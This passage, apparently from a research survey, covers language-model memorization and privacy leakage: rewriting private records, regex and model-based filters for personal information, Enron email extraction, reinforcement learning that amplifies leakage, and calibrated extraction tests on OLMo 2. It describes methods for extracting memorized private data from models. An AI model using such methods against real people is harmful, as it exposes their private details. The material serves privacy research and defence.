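Jang and colleagues' experiments also suggest that turning some web pages into questions and answers could make facts from other pages easier to retrieve. The effect may be small in practice, because large web corpora already contain many questions, lists and dialogues.

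Kirchenbauer, Mongkolsupawan and colleagues (2025), in *FictionalQA*, compared training on fact sheets with training on more varied documents. They had GPT-4o invent 100 events and write a structured fact sheet about each, along with documents in five styles, such as news articles and blog posts. They finetuned Llama and Gemma models on 5% fiction and 95% ordinary web text, and tested them with multiple-choice questions about the events.

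Models trained on the fact sheets soon predicted them almost perfectly, but improved least on the questions. Models trained on the varied documents improved more. This agrees with Hubble's result for prompts with only a name, but the experiment does not isolate variety as the cause. There were far fewer fact sheets than documents, so the models trained on each sheet more times.

Accuracy also rose on questions about events the models had never read about, though by slightly less, so some of the improvement must have come from the general style and content of the invented material. Kirchenbauer and colleagues could not separate this effect from the learning of individual facts.

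### Rewriting private records before finetuning

Rewriting can also be a deliberate privacy measure. Zhao, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2026) tested it on 5,000 artificial patient records in *Exploring the Empirical Privacy Landscape of Synthetic Data*. They added 100 records that each ended with the name of an invented medicine, and included each one between 1 and 64 times. A language model rewrote every copy separately, and the researchers finetuned two open models on the rewritten records.

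The researchers compared two instructions for the rewriting model. The plain instruction was to preserve every medical fact, and the privacy-aware one was to replace rare or identifying details with plausible fictional ones. To test for leakage, the researchers gave the finetuned model an original record up to the name of the medicine, then ranked the true name against 6,300 other invented names by the probability the model assigned to each. The table shows how often the true name ranked first.

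| Method | Qwen3.5-4B | gpt-oss-20b |
|---|---|---|
| Original records | 86% | 73% |
| Original records with Goldfish loss | 53% | 37% |
| Plain rewriting by Qwen3.5-4B | 30% | 7% |
| Privacy-aware rewriting by Qwen3.5-4B | 24% | 6% |
| Plain rewriting by GPT-5.5 | 12% | 4% |
| Privacy-aware rewriting by GPT-5.5 | 5% | 1% |

Here the Goldfish loss skipped about a quarter of the tokens, compared with 2% in Apertus, and still left many of these short names exposed.

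Plain rewriting cut leakage substantially even though the instruction was to keep the medicines, so much of the reduction probably came from changes to the surrounding text. The low percentages may also partly reflect unfamiliar prompts, because the tests used the original wording, which a model trained on rewritten records had never seen. The Hubble models trained on paraphrases also did worse when the prompt closely followed the original biography.

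The privacy-aware instruction helped most when GPT-5.5 did the rewriting, probably because a more capable model is better at spotting identifying details. The instruction still failed occasionally. Of the 20 medicines with 16 copies each, the finetuned Qwen model had a 0.5% chance of producing one in a single attempt and a chance of about 10^−11 of producing the next most likely, so average leakage can be very low even when one patient is still exposed.

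Zhao and colleagues also asked the models direct questions, such as which medicine starting with "M" a named patient took. Across all the methods they tried, leakage through questions correlated closely with leakage through continuing the record (0.84 for Qwen and 0.85 for gpt-oss). Among the methods that leaked most when continuing the record, the correlations fell to 0.39 and 0.05. Some drop is expected because correlations tend to weaken within a narrow range. Still, a developer who measured only one kind of leakage could misjudge the other.

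In this experiment, training once on five rewrites of each record gave results similar to training five times on a single rewrite, so the number of different wordings made little difference. This does not contradict Hubble, because five versions in a short finetuning run are a much weaker test of variety than dozens of versions spread through pretraining.

The rates should not be applied to pretraining. After finetuning on the original records, the Qwen model generated a medicine's name 16% of the time when the name appeared only once. Hubble's pretrained models memorized almost no text that appeared only once.

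### How source wording survives rewriting

Source wording can reach a model trained on synthetic text in at least three ways. The rewriting model may keep quotations and names, it may reproduce passages from its own training data, or the developer may generate many similar versions of one source.

Rewriting models usually keep names, because developers want the new text to be accurate. Yu and Xiong (2026), in *Generating Pretraining Tokens from Organic Data for Data-Bound Scaling*, trained small models to reword documents or turn them into other formats, such as questions and answers. For 76% of the 1,000 documents checked, the names of people, places and other entities in the reformatted text and its source overlapped by more than 80%. A model trained on a rewrite that keeps every detail can still supply those details, as Hubble's 8B model did after training on paraphrases.

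There is less evidence on quotations. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Synthetic Bootstrapped Pretraining*, measured how often a model's output copies its whole source document, which is an extreme case. They trained a model to write a new document related to a given one, then used up to 250 billion tokens of its output in pretraining runs of a trillion tokens. They used a language model to compare samples of 1,000 outputs with their sources, and it classified between 0.1% and 0.9% as near-identical.

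In the run with the most synthetic text, the share of copied documents was 0.3%. If those documents were of average length, they would contain about 750 million tokens. The check counted only documents that matched their source except for spacing, line breaks and punctuation, so it would miss a new article that quoted three paragraphs of its source. The generator was also meant to write new documents, so a model asked to paraphrase might keep more of the original.

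Recitation is harder to detect because the copied passage is not in the document being rewritten. It could expose someone whose details the developer never collected, or bring back a passage the developer had removed as a duplicate. Yu and Xiong found that a small model without special training gave incorrect or unsupported answers in 57% of its reformatted outputs. They did not check how much of this came from memorized text and how much the model made up.

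In *The Canary's Echo*, Meeus, Wutschitz and colleagues (2025) measured how much a generator's output reveals about its finetuning data. They finetuned Mistral-7B on movie reviews or news articles with planted records, then had it write a synthetic dataset of the same kind. An attacker who saw only the synthetic text tried to distinguish the planted records from ones the researchers had left out. The attack scored 71% for reviews and 66% for news, where 50% is no better than guessing.

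A planted record needed about eight times as many copies to be as detectable from the synthetic text as from the finetuned model's probabilities. The generator easily memorized very unusual records, but they had little effect on its output because the prompts asked for ordinary reviews or news. Records with an ordinary opening and an unusual ending left clearer traces in the synthetic text. A standard business letter that ends with a private phone number has this structure.

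These scores measure whether someone can tell that a record was in the training data. They do not show that the synthetic text contains the record or that anyone could reconstruct it. They also come from finetuning experiments, and there appears to be no equivalent measurement of how often a generator reproduces its pretraining data while rewording web pages.

Generating many versions of the same source can restore the repetition that deduplication removed. In Yu and Xiong's largest run, the model trained on about 70 billion tokens derived from 4 billion tokens of original text, or about 17 for every original token. Some were exact repeats and the rest were rewrites. If the values that Shilov and colleagues found for full paraphrases can be added together, ten paraphrases would reinforce a passage's wording about as much as one to three exact copies.

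Yang and colleagues looked for near-duplicates among a million synthetic documents. They found 0.8% in one of the trillion-token runs and 0.3% in the other, similar to the 0.7% they found in real text. But this check shows little about how similar outputs from the same source are. The generator drew at random on about 60 million source documents, so in a sample of a million outputs, about 98% would be the only one from their source. Comparing several outputs from the same document would be a better test.

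### What small studies can show about trillions of tokens

As of December 2026, no one appears to have published an extraction test on a model trained on trillions of rephrased tokens. The trillion-token runs by Yang and colleagues are among the closest large experiments, but checking synthetic documents for copies does not show what the models memorized. Outsiders cannot easily run such a test on Trinity Large without its training corpus.

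The smaller studies suggest that replacing a page with paraphrases should make its exact wording harder to extract, provided that the developer removes the original and does not generate a very large number of similar versions. They also suggest that the facts can remain retrievable unless the rewriting removes them, and that repeating them often enough in varied wording may make them easier to retrieve by name. The evidence for this last effect in pretraining comes from a single 8B model.

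Predicting how often this happens in a large commercial model is much harder. If memorization depends on relative frequency, 64 rewordings in Hubble's 100 billion tokens correspond to about 11,000 in Trinity Large's 17 trillion. Few private individuals' biographies appear that often, so dilution should protect most of them. But Trinity Large has about 50 times as many weights as the 8B Hubble model, and larger models memorize text after fewer repetitions. No experiment has measured how these two effects combine for paraphrases at this scale.

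Hubble's training data also differs from a heavily synthetic corpus in ways that could affect the result. Nearly all of Hubble's data was ordinary web text. If rewrites make up a large share of the corpus and many are questions and answers, the model may become better at retrieving facts in general. But Hubble's paraphrases kept every personal detail, while an ordinary rewriting model may drop some.

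Researchers could test this more directly by planting invented biographies in web pages and then rewriting the pages. They could train one model on the original pages and another on the rewrites, then test whether each model continues the biographies word for word and whether it can answer questions about a person when given only the name.

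## Enron email addresses: what removing personal information changes

Paraphrasing a page can leave every personal detail in place, so developers who want a model to know less about private individuals have to find and remove those details. How much this helps depends on which details their filters miss and on how the model handles the ones that remain. Several experiments have studied the second factor using email addresses from Enron, an American energy company. A federal regulator made its staff's emails public during an investigation.

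The Pythia models were trained on the Pile, a dataset with little filtering. In *Personal Information Parroting in Language Models*, Subramani, Ghate and Diab (2026) collected 483 email addresses, IP addresses and phone numbers from the Pile, checked them by hand, and gave the models up to 80 tokens of the text before each one. The model with 6.9 billion parameters completed 13.6% of them exactly. The rate was 19.6% for email addresses, 14.2% for IP addresses and 3% to 5% for phone numbers.

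Some of these completions may have been guesses. Luo and colleagues ran a similar test on mGPT, a multilingual model with 13 billion weights, which reproduced 1.1% of email addresses and 0.2% of phone numbers. When it reproduced an email address, the prompt already contained a string matching, on average, about 90% of the address. The model almost never succeeded when the overlap was below half.

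### Patterns for emails and phone numbers

The filter that needs the least compute is a regular expression, a pattern that matches the usual format of a type of identifier. Researchers judge filters by precision, the share of flagged items that really are personal information, and recall, the share of real items that the filter finds. Subramani and colleagues ran improved patterns over the whole Pile and estimated their precision by checking a sample of matches by hand.

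| Type | Matches in the Pile | Estimated real items | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Email addresses | 16.4 million | 12.6 million | 77% |
| IP addresses | 7.8 million | 4.4 million | 57% |
| North American phone numbers | 1.28 million | 278,000 | 22% |
| The same with country code | 172,000 | 29,000 | 17% |

Email addresses are easy to recognize by their @ sign, but a ten-digit phone number can look like a part number or a constant in code. The researchers did not measure recall, which would have meant reading whole documents for details the patterns had missed.

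Some developers don't filter phone numbers because the many false matches would damage a lot of text. *GlotCC* (2024), which describes a web corpus for minority languages, gives this reason for replacing only email and IP addresses. Penedo and colleagues also anonymized only these two types in FineWeb, and *EngGPT2* (2026) warns that names and phone numbers may remain in FineWeb-2, the multilingual counterpart of FineWeb. These filters do cover the two types of personal information that Pythia reproduced most often.

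*Dolma* (2024), a report on an earlier Allen Institute corpus, describes a filter that also covers phone numbers. The filter replaces matches with placeholders in documents that have five or fewer, and drops documents that have more, because those pages probably contain other personal details too.

Even after this filtering, contact details were overrepresented among the passages a model memorized. *The Impact of Training Order on Memorization and Forgetting* (Leybzon, 2024) tested a model trained on Dolma and used another model to sort the passages by type. Contact information made up 1.59% of the memorized passages but only 0.48% of a random sample. The sorting was imperfect, and some of these passages may contain placeholders instead of the original details, so the figures do not measure how many people had their details exposed.

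### Names need a trained recogniser

No pattern can separate a person's name from other capitalized words. *Redacting Personal Data* (2026) compared four filters on 100 documents containing 900 personal details. The pattern-based filter found 800. It missed the name of every person given as a reference, and found the names of the documents' main subjects only because it had them in advance. The three filters that included a trained language model found all 900, but took between 13 and 38 milliseconds per document, compared with 0.2 for the pattern-based filter. Subramani and colleagues consider such tools too slow for pretraining data.

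Filters score much lower on harder tests. Presidio, Microsoft's open-source tool for detecting personal information, was one of the three filters with a perfect score. In *REDACT* (2026), a benchmark covering 25 languages, it found 23% of complete mentions, 7% of disguised ones and 2% of partial ones. It found 23% of the least sensitive details and 7% of the most sensitive. Large language models did best, and were strongest on the most sensitive details. A recall figure is therefore hard to interpret without knowing what the test documents looked like.

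Recall also varies by type of personal information. In *Reconstruction of Personally Identifiable Information from Proprietary Data in Supervised Fine-Tuned Models* (2026), the filter found every email address without a false match, but only 52% to 62% of locations. It found every personal date by masking nearly everything that looked like a date, so only 13% of the dates it masked were personal.

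Newer tools for detecting personal information make a similar trade-off. *GLiNER2-PII* (2026) tested several on legal and medical text. OpenAI's Privacy Filter found about two-thirds of the personal details, but only about a quarter of the passages it flagged exactly matched one. The best model tested found about 70% of the details.

### Facts about a named person

The invented biography of Ilse Varga contains a birth date and a home town but no email address or phone number, so the filters used on most web corpora would leave it unchanged. Masking her name would break the link between her and these facts. But masking every name would also remove information about public figures that a model should learn.

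Jiang, Araújo and colleagues (2025) measured this drawback in *Generative Data Refinement*. They generated descriptions of 10,000 fictional companies, treating the current chief executive's identity as public and the incoming one's as private. They then trained small Gemini models on three versions of the data and asked the models about both executives.

| Training data | Correct on public facts | Correct on private facts |
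|---|---|---|
| Original | 32% | 26% |
| Masked by a commercial detector | 0% | 0% |
| Rewritten by a language model | 25% | 0% |

The detector masked names whether or not they were private, while the rewriting model used context to identify the private ones. Rewriting also did better in a separate test on more than 20,000 artificial sentences containing 108 types of identifier. It removed 99% of the identifiers, while the detector found 53%. But Jiang and colleagues estimate that, in the worst case, rewriting a dataset takes about a third as much computation as training on it. Smaller rewriting models would need less computation.

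*Olmo 3* used a method that took less compute to filter its academic PDFs. One model checked the first page of each document for sensitive identifiers or facts tied to a person, such as medical or employment details. A smaller model then read the first 5,000 characters to identify the type of document. Rules based on both results kept a conference paper that names its authors' employers but removed a bank statement with the same information. The filter dropped 4.9% of the documents. Because the models read only the beginning of each document, they could miss a patient's details in an appendix.

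Zhao and colleagues tested the effect of removing only identifiers from patient records. OpenAI's Privacy Filter replaced names, addresses and phone numbers with placeholders but left the invented medicines. Models finetuned on these records generally predicted the medicines about as well as models finetuned on the originals. This shows that the models remembered the medicines, but not necessarily that they could link one to a named patient, because the filter had removed the names. Someone who already knew a patient's other conditions and prescriptions might still be able to infer the missing medicine.

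### Addresses that surface later

These tests treat each detail separately, but removing or adding one person's details can also change what a model reveals about others. Borkar, Jagielski and colleagues (*Privacy Ripple Effects from Adding or Removing Personal Information*, 2025) studied this mainly with GPT-2 XL, which has 1.5 billion weights. They inserted email addresses from the Enron corpus into Wikipedia articles, each once, and finetuned the model on those articles. Before finetuning, they checked that the model did not produce the addresses in response to their test prompts.

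The researchers saved the model after every tenth of training and gave each version 25,000 short prompts taken from unrelated web pages. They counted an address as extracted if it appeared in both the output and the training data. This is close to the outsider's method of Nasr and colleagues, because the prompts do not contain the text that came before the address in training.

Some addresses were not extractable just after the model trained on them but became extractable later, without appearing again in the training data. Borkar and colleagues call this assisted memorization, and it accounted for up to a third of the memorization they observed. Late in training, it was about three times as common as memorization that showed up immediately.

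The researchers tested whether these addresses would have become extractable regardless of the text that came later in training. They chose four addresses and repeated the training between first appearance and extraction seven times with different text. The addresses became extractable in only 36% of the trials on average, so extraction depended partly on the later text.

They then looked for what the effective text had in common. For 177 assisted addresses, they removed later passages containing names that also occurred in the address, then repeated that part of the training. Only 10 of the addresses were still extractable. A statistical model could predict which of several addresses with the same first name would become extractable, and its most useful predictor was the number of two-token sequences the address shared with the later text.

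These results suggest that training on text about other people can lead a model to output an address it has only partly memorized. Suppose a model has trained once on the invented address jane.porter@example.com and partly memorized it. Training on a later article about someone else called Porter makes "porter" more likely in general, which may be enough to make it the model's most likely continuation after "jane.". A developer checking that article for Jane Porter's personal information would find none.

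Duan and colleagues recovered hidden passages by adding random noise to a model's weights. In the Enron experiments, ordinary training on ordinary text had a similar effect.

### Adding and removing other people

In a second experiment, Borkar and colleagues built ten datasets. The first contained 10% of the addresses, and each later dataset added another 10% to the one before it. They finetuned a separate model on each dataset for three passes. With random sampling, they extracted 57 addresses from the model finetuned on half of the addresses and 283, about five times as many, from the model finetuned on all of them.

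People whose addresses were already in the data also became more exposed. The model trained on all the addresses revealed more than seven times as many from the first 10% as the model trained on that 10% alone. In 41 of 45 such comparisons between a smaller and a larger dataset, the model trained on more addresses revealed more of the addresses found in both. Part of the increase may be because a model trained on more email addresses probably writes them more often, which gives each remembered address more chances to appear.

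The third experiment simulated people asking a developer to delete their data. The researchers used greedy decoding to extract as many email addresses as they could from a model, removed those addresses from the data, finetuned the original model again, and repeated the test with the same prompts. Each of the first three removals made new addresses extractable. After the fourth, the researchers extracted none. Removing a random 10% of the addresses also exposed new ones.

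Retraining a model can change its output even when the data stay the same, so the researchers also trained five models without removing anything. The models trained after a removal revealed more unique addresses than these controls in every comparison.

The newly exposed addresses were already close to being extracted from the first model, which gave them higher probabilities than the addresses that were never extracted. With greedy decoding, removing one address may let the next most likely one take its place. The risk to the owner of a newly exposed address may therefore have risen less than the change from "not extracted" to "extracted" suggests. Probabilistic extraction could measure the increase by comparing the address's probability before and after the removal.

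### How far finetuning stands in for pretraining

The rates in these experiments are probably much higher than they would be in pretraining. The researchers trained on batches of eight sequences of 128 tokens, so a ten-token address made up about 1% of a batch. The same address would make up less than one part in 13 million of one of Trinity Large's batches, which contain 134 million tokens. Hubble's results for single copies also point to much lower rates in pretraining.

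The mechanism is more likely to carry over to pretraining, since names and domains overlap in any large corpus. Borkar and colleagues also saw assisted memorization in Llama 3 8B and Gemma 2B, and it was weaker in smaller GPT-2 models, so using a larger model does not seem to remove it. But in pretraining, trillions of tokens of other text could lower an address's probability as well as raise it, and these experiments cannot show which effect would be stronger. They are a better guide to finetuning on a company's own emails or support tickets, where the dataset is small and full of names.

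They also do not show whether later training can expose what a model memorized in pretraining, because the addresses and the text that exposed them both came from the finetuning data. In *Sleeping Secrets*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) compared two otherwise similar models, only one of which had previously trained on Enron addresses. Further training raised recovery of the addresses from 42% to 63% in that model but had no effect on the other. Here too, the researchers themselves had taught the model the addresses.

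### Reinforcement learning on harmless questions

Zhang and Mireshghallah (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning on Benign Facts Amplifies Leakage of Memorized Private Data*, tested email addresses that released models had already memorized. They trained the models with reinforcement learning, in which a model tries out answers and the rewarded ones become more likely. They rewarded correct answers to 1,052 factual questions, many about obscure subjects. This training data contained no email addresses.

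Before and after this training, they prompted three models for the addresses of 200 people in the Enron corpus, allowing several attempts for each. They had excluded addresses in common formats, such as first and last name separated by a dot. They also used prompts that named no one and asked for any Enron addresses the models could produce.

| Model | Weights | Recovered by name, before | After | Real addresses listed, before | After |
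|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 8 billion | 0.5% | 5.0% | 0 | 16 |
| Qwen3.5-397B-A17B | 397 billion | 5.0% | 13.5% | 5 | 65 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 671 billion | 15.5% | 37.0% | 50 | 83 |

For DeepSeek-V3.1, this is an increase from 31 people to 74. The absolute increase was greatest in the largest model, but the three models also differ in design and training data, so size may not be the reason.

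A model that invented addresses more often after training could score higher by luck. To check for this, the researchers also tested the models on 100 fictional people, using decoy addresses that do not occur in the corpus. The models recovered none of the decoys before or after training. When DeepSeek-V3.1 listed addresses freely, 82% of them were real both before and after training.

The decoys are an imperfect control. Each combined a fragment of a name with a two-digit number, which made it very hard to guess, whereas some of the real addresses may follow less common but guessable formats, such as a nickname and a surname. Decoys in those formats would have been a stricter test. Still, the steady share of real addresses in the free lists is evidence against a general rise in invented addresses.

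Changes in refusal rates explain little of the increase in leakage. DeepSeek-V3.1 refused 8.8% of the requests both before and after training, and Qwen3-8B's refusal rate fell only from 86% to 81%. Qwen3-8B's scores on a short general knowledge test also stayed about the same, so routine checks of ability and refusals might not reveal the increase.

A likely explanation is that practice in recalling obscure facts improved recall of other stored facts, including addresses. This would fit the finetuning experiments by Jang and colleagues, in which models that had learned to retrieve some facts could also retrieve new ones. The reported increases are probably near the upper end of what this training produced, because they come from the saved version of each model that recovered the most addresses. The Enron emails are public and probably copied in many places online, so the rates may not apply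 to someone whose address appears on a single web page.

### Testing the model that people use

Developers usually follow pretraining with finetuning and reinforcement learning, so a leakage rate measured on the pretrained base model may not hold for the released one. Training a model to refuse requests for private details can lower the rate, and training it to recall facts can raise it. In *Unintended Memorization of Sensitive Information in Fine-Tuned Language Models* (2026), finetuning Llama 3.2 1B increased leakage on one dataset but reduced it on a small set of pathology records, perhaps because the base model had been guessing plausible details. Google found no personal information in Gemma's memorized output, but that finding applies only to the versions and prompts tested, and anyone who downloads a model's weights can train it further.

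Filtering still reduces the risk. A model can guess an address that was never in its training data, but it can't memorize it, and the experiment with ten datasets suggests that removing many addresses also protects some of the people whose addresses remain. But even a filter that found 99% of the Pile's estimated 12.6 million email addresses would leave about 126,000. Their owners would be safer on average, though later training on similar names, or the removal of someone else's address, could still make any one of these addresses extractable. A developer who deletes addresses on request and retrains would need to test whether the new model reveals the remaining addresses as well as the deleted ones.

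## OLMo 2: separating memorization from predictable text

Models can predict some ordinary prose without having memorized it, just as they can predict some email addresses. To measure how often this happens, researchers need similar text that they know was not in the training data.

OLMo 2, the predecessor of Olmo 3, is well suited to separating memorization from predictable text because its filtered training corpus is public, so anyone can check whether it contains a given passage. The Allen Institute for AI released the model in versions with 1, 7, 13 and 32 billion weights, and its report, *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025), calls the family fully open.

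### How a matched comparison works

*Extractable Memorization from First Principles* (Cooper et al.) first shows how an extraction test can go wrong. The researchers asked the chat version of OLMo 2 32B to repeat 3,000 passages from its training data, and it repeated 70.1% of them exactly. But it also repeated 70.6% of 3,000 passages from newer Wikipedia articles. The model was copying from the prompt, so the test did not show memorization.

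A serious extraction test can have a milder form of this flaw, because a good model predicts some unseen text exactly. A matched comparison measures how often that happens and corrects for it.

1. Choose passages from the training data. The researchers took 5,000 from Wikipedia entries dated between January 2021 and December 2023, when OLMo 2's training data end.
2. Choose control passages of the same kind and length that the model cannot have seen. These were 5,000 passages from entries dated 2024.
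3. Give the model the first 50 tokens of each passage and calculate the probability that it produces the true continuation.
4. Choose an acceptable false-positive rate and use the controls alone to set a threshold. For a rate of 0.1%, the threshold is the fifth-highest control score.
5. Count a training passage as memorized only if its score exceeds the threshold. Then subtract the false-positive rate from the share of passages that pass.

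The fourth step works because a passage that was not in the training data would score like one more control, so it would be equally likely to take any of the 5,001 places in the ranking. The chance that it beats the fifth-highest control is therefore 5/5,001, or just under 0.1%. This is an average over possible sets of controls. The threshold from any one set could be looser or stricter, with a true false-positive rate between 0.03% and 0.20% in 95% of cases.

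Anything that makes text easier to predict, such as a stock phrase or a hint in the prompt, should raise the controls' scores and therefore the threshold. A passage scoring below the threshold may still be memorized, so the result is a minimum estimate of memorization. For a single book, the researchers set the threshold with a later book by the same author.

### Results for OLMo 2 32B

The table compares greedy decoding with scoring by probability.

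| | 10-token continuations | 50-token continuations |
|---|---|---|
| Training passages reproduced by greedy decoding | 7.54% | 0.74% |
| False-positive floor for greedy decoding | 1.84% | 0.04% |
| Probability threshold at a 0.1% false-positive rate | 0.95 | 0.0000089 |
| Calibrated memorization at that rate | 1.06% | 2.64% |

With 10-token continuations, the apparent extraction rate is 7.54%, and the floor is about 24% of that. Without controls, the full 7.54% would have looked like memorization. The comparison doesn't identify which reproduced passages the model merely predicted.

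With 50-token continuations, the model reproduced only one of the 5,000 controls. The calculation adds one to both counts, so the floor is 2/5,001, about twice the observed rate. The matching control contained text from before the cutoff, so the match isn't evidence that the model can reproduce text it hasn't seen.

Scoring by probability finds more memorization in the 50-token continuations than greedy decoding, 2.64% compared with 0.74%, because it also counts passages that contain a token other than the model's first choice. A passage can reach the probability threshold used here with an average probability of about 79% per token. The passage that greedy decoding missed in the example from Hayes and colleagues had a probability about 18,000 times this threshold. The threshold can be this low because the model almost never gives unseen 50-token continuations that much probability. Unseen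 10-token continuations are often so predictable that a memorized one can be distinguished only when the model is nearly certain of it.

The higher figure therefore includes passages the model memorized more weakly, some of which would be hard to extract by sampling. A passage at the threshold appears about once in 112,000 attempts, and it takes about 340,000 attempts to have a 95% chance of seeing it. Cooper and colleagues propose calling a passage extractable only if it passes the threshold and someone could produce it within a realistic number of attempts, for example 100,000.

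### How the threshold changes the rate

The calibrated rate also depends on how many false positives the researchers accept. They tested three sizes of OLMo 2 on the same passages with 50-token continuations. This time they let the models sample any token, instead of only the 40 most probable, and removed controls that contained older text.

| False-positive rate | 7B | 13B | 32B |
|---|---|---|---|
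| 0.1% | 2.74% | 3.68% | 3.70% |
| 1% | 7.62% | 9.08% | 11.38% |
| 10% | 15.78% | 19.82% | 23.22% |

All these figures are net of the expected false positives. Loosening the threshold increases the measured memorization because many training passages score only slightly higher than unseen text. The 13B and 32B models are indistinguishable at the strictest threshold, but the 32B model clearly memorizes more at the looser ones.

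Choosing the controls is difficult even when the training corpus is public, because a page written in 2024 can reuse older text. The researchers found that 12 of their 5,000 controls did so. These 12 matter most at the strictest setting, where the highest control score becomes the threshold. Removing them raised the calibrated rate at that setting from 0.44% to 3.06%.

Controls that contain training text make the test too conservative. The opposite error, counting some predictable training passages as memorized, is more worrying. It will occur if articles from 2024 are harder to predict than earlier ones, perhaps because they describe new events, and therefore score too low.

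In *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence*, Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues (2026) show how large such a shift can be. They reran the final 50 billion tokens of OLMo 2 1B's pretraining with extra documents inserted, mostly scientific papers, Wikipedia pages and posts from question-and-answer sites. To choose the documents, they sorted candidates into 7,814 pairs matched by source, length and difficulty, then picked one document from each pair at random. The comparison model was the Allen Institute's own run, which used the same data in the same order without the insertions.

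A single insertion of a scientific paper made its tokens about 2.3% more probable on average than those of its omitted partner. But the omitted papers' tokens were also about 4.3% more probable than in the comparison model, because training on some papers improved the model's predictions for others. Without the omitted papers, the researchers would have mistaken this general improvement for memorization.

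The experiment also shows that documents seen only once are hard to detect. One of the main tests detected only 3.8% of documents inserted once, at a false-positive rate of 1%, even with the nearly identical comparison model, which no outsider would normally have.

### Repetition and the last stage of training

Banaei and colleagues inserted some scientific papers up to 32 times. The effect on probability grew almost in proportion to the number of copies, and the test began to detect most papers at between four and eight copies. As in Hubble, extracting a paper would probably take more copies than detecting it.

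*LLMs Can Leak Training Data But Do They Want To?* (2026) measured extraction from the newer Olmo 3 directly. The model reproduced the continuation in 0.2% of outputs for passages that occurred once in the training data, 0.9% for those that occurred two to nine times, and 2.8% for those that occurred at least ten times. The first figure is very uncertain because it represents only about two outputs, from 86 passages with about ten outputs each. Passages that were extracted at least once appeared in about seven of their ten outputs on average, so a few attempts would have found most of them.

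*Studying Memorization Dynamics in Large Language Models Across Pre-Training* (2026) tested versions of OLMo 2 13B saved throughout training. Memorization increased with repetition. Text from the final stage of training, when the developers lower the learning rate, was significantly easier to extract than earlier text, even though the model had trained on it fewer times. Wei and colleagues likewise found that Hubble models remembered text seen late in training better than text seen early.

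In the 1B experiment, documents inserted in the first 4,000 of the final stage's 23,852 updates kept at most about 21% of their peak effect by the end. Yet the effects of early and late documents differed little in the finished model. The model had less time to forget late documents, but it also learned less from them because the learning rate was falling towards zero, and these two effects probably roughly cancelled out. Text from the final stage can therefore be easier to extract than text from the much longer training before it, even if its position within that stage matters little.

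Developers often finish pretraining by averaging the weights of several versions of a model. In the 13B study, the averaged models were often easier to extract text from than any of the versions averaged, even though their prediction errors made them look less overfitted to the training data. A developer who monitored only prediction error would miss the increased risk of extraction. After Banaei and colleagues put their 1B model through the full official finetuning and reinforcement learning procedure, 89% of the average effect of inserting a document remained.

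### Can a model complete text that developers removed?

*Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On* raises a more basic objection to extraction tests. The researchers trained GPT-2-style models on 33.6 billion tokens of educational web pages, then prompted them with the first 25 tokens of every training document. The 1.6-billion-weight model completed the next 25 tokens exactly for 151,598 sequences. The researchers then deleted every exact copy of these sequences from the training data and trained new models from scratch. The new models still completed up to about 40% of the deleted sequences.

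When the researchers used a stricter filter, deleting every stretch of text that shared even five consecutive tokens with one of the sequences, the share that the new models completed fell sharply, to about 1%. Most of the sequences they still completed followed an obvious pattern, such as counting in Roman numerals.

The researchers also took a random sample of the sequences that a model still produced after they were deleted from its training data, and found near-duplicates of every one in the original data. They conclude that no fixed length of shared text can determine whether a passage is "in" a training set. They report no case in which a model composed a distinctive passage without near-duplicates in its training data.

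In a second experiment, they exploited this weakness by finetuning models on altered copies of a recent text, with about half the tokens in each copy replaced by random ones. Even a model with half a billion weights then reproduced the original word for word. This is an extreme version of the effect that Shilov and colleagues measured with altered copies. A developer who finds no exact copies of an article in the training data therefore can't rule out that the model will reproduce it.

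*Train Once, Answer All* (2025) repeated the deletion experiment with OLMo 2 1B, removing 1,000 sequences that the model could complete. Many of the sequences the model completed were licences and other boilerplate, which are especially likely to have near-copies elsewhere.

Cooper and colleagues reply that near-duplicates are, in practice, training data, so completing such a passage is evidence of memorization. This fits what the original researchers found when they looked for near-copies, and much of the disagreement is about definitions. By Cooper and colleagues' standard, anyone who claims that a passage was absent from the training data must rule out near-copies as well as exact ones.

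The matched comparison accounts for the remaining cases, in which the model continues a predictable pattern. If a few in every thousand unseen Wikipedia passages are lists that the model can continue, the controls will include some of them, and the threshold will allow for a similar number in the training data. This guards against error in the overall rate better than in a claim about a single passage. A list of Roman numerals could pass a threshold set mainly on prose without being memorized, so evidence that it was memorized would have to come from a comparison with similar lists.

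The objection is still a good reason to distrust completion tests that lack controls, especially short ones. In the deletion experiment, the model had to produce only 25 tokens, half the usual number.

### Why 0.74% is not a fall from 1.62%

Biderman and colleagues found that Pythia 12B reproduced 1.62% of its training sequences. Comparing this figure with those for OLMo 2 32B does not justify concluding either that better data reduced memorization or that memorization rose. The 0.74% figure for OLMo 2 32B is less than half of Pythia's, while the calibrated figure of 2.64% is more than 60% higher.

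The Pythia figure covers the whole Pile, including code and licences, while the OLMo 2 figure covers only recent Wikipedia entries. Chen, Han and Miyao (2026), in *A Comparative Analysis of LLM Memorization at Statistical and Internal Levels*, sorted the sequences that Pythia 12B had memorized and found that 74% were highly structured text, such as code or mathematics, and only 9% were free prose. The Wikipedia sample therefore leaves out most of the material that raises Pythia's rate.

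The Pythia test also used shorter passages, with a 32-token opening and a 32-token continuation instead of 50 tokens for each. With the same opening, any passage that matches for 50 tokens also matches for 32, and any that matches for 32 also matches for 10. OLMo 2's rate for 32-token continuations must therefore lie between its 50-token rate of 0.74% and its 10-token rate of 7.54%, a range that includes Pythia's 1.62%. Shortening the opening to 32 tokens as well would probably lower the rate somewhat.

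Both figures count exact matches, but only the OLMo 2 test has matched controls, so it is unknown how much of the Pythia figure is predictable text. The Pythia prompts also came from the beginning of training sequences, where Xu and colleagues found that models recalled planted text best. The OLMo 2 model is more than twice as large as the Pythia model, which would tend to raise its rate.

Chen and colleagues removed some of these differences by testing Pythia and three generations of OLMo with 32-token openings and continuations. Rates varied up to a hundredfold across all the model families they tested. StarCoder, a family trained on code, had the highest rate, nearly 10%, and the first OLMo models had the lowest. Olmo 3 had a lower rate than OLMo 2 at the same sizes, which the researchers attribute to Olmo 3's larger corpus.

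However, they drew each model's passages from its own training data, using a different list of text types for each corpus. Their comparison therefore shows how much of its own data each model reproduces, but not whether a particular article is less likely to be reproduced if it's in a newer corpus.

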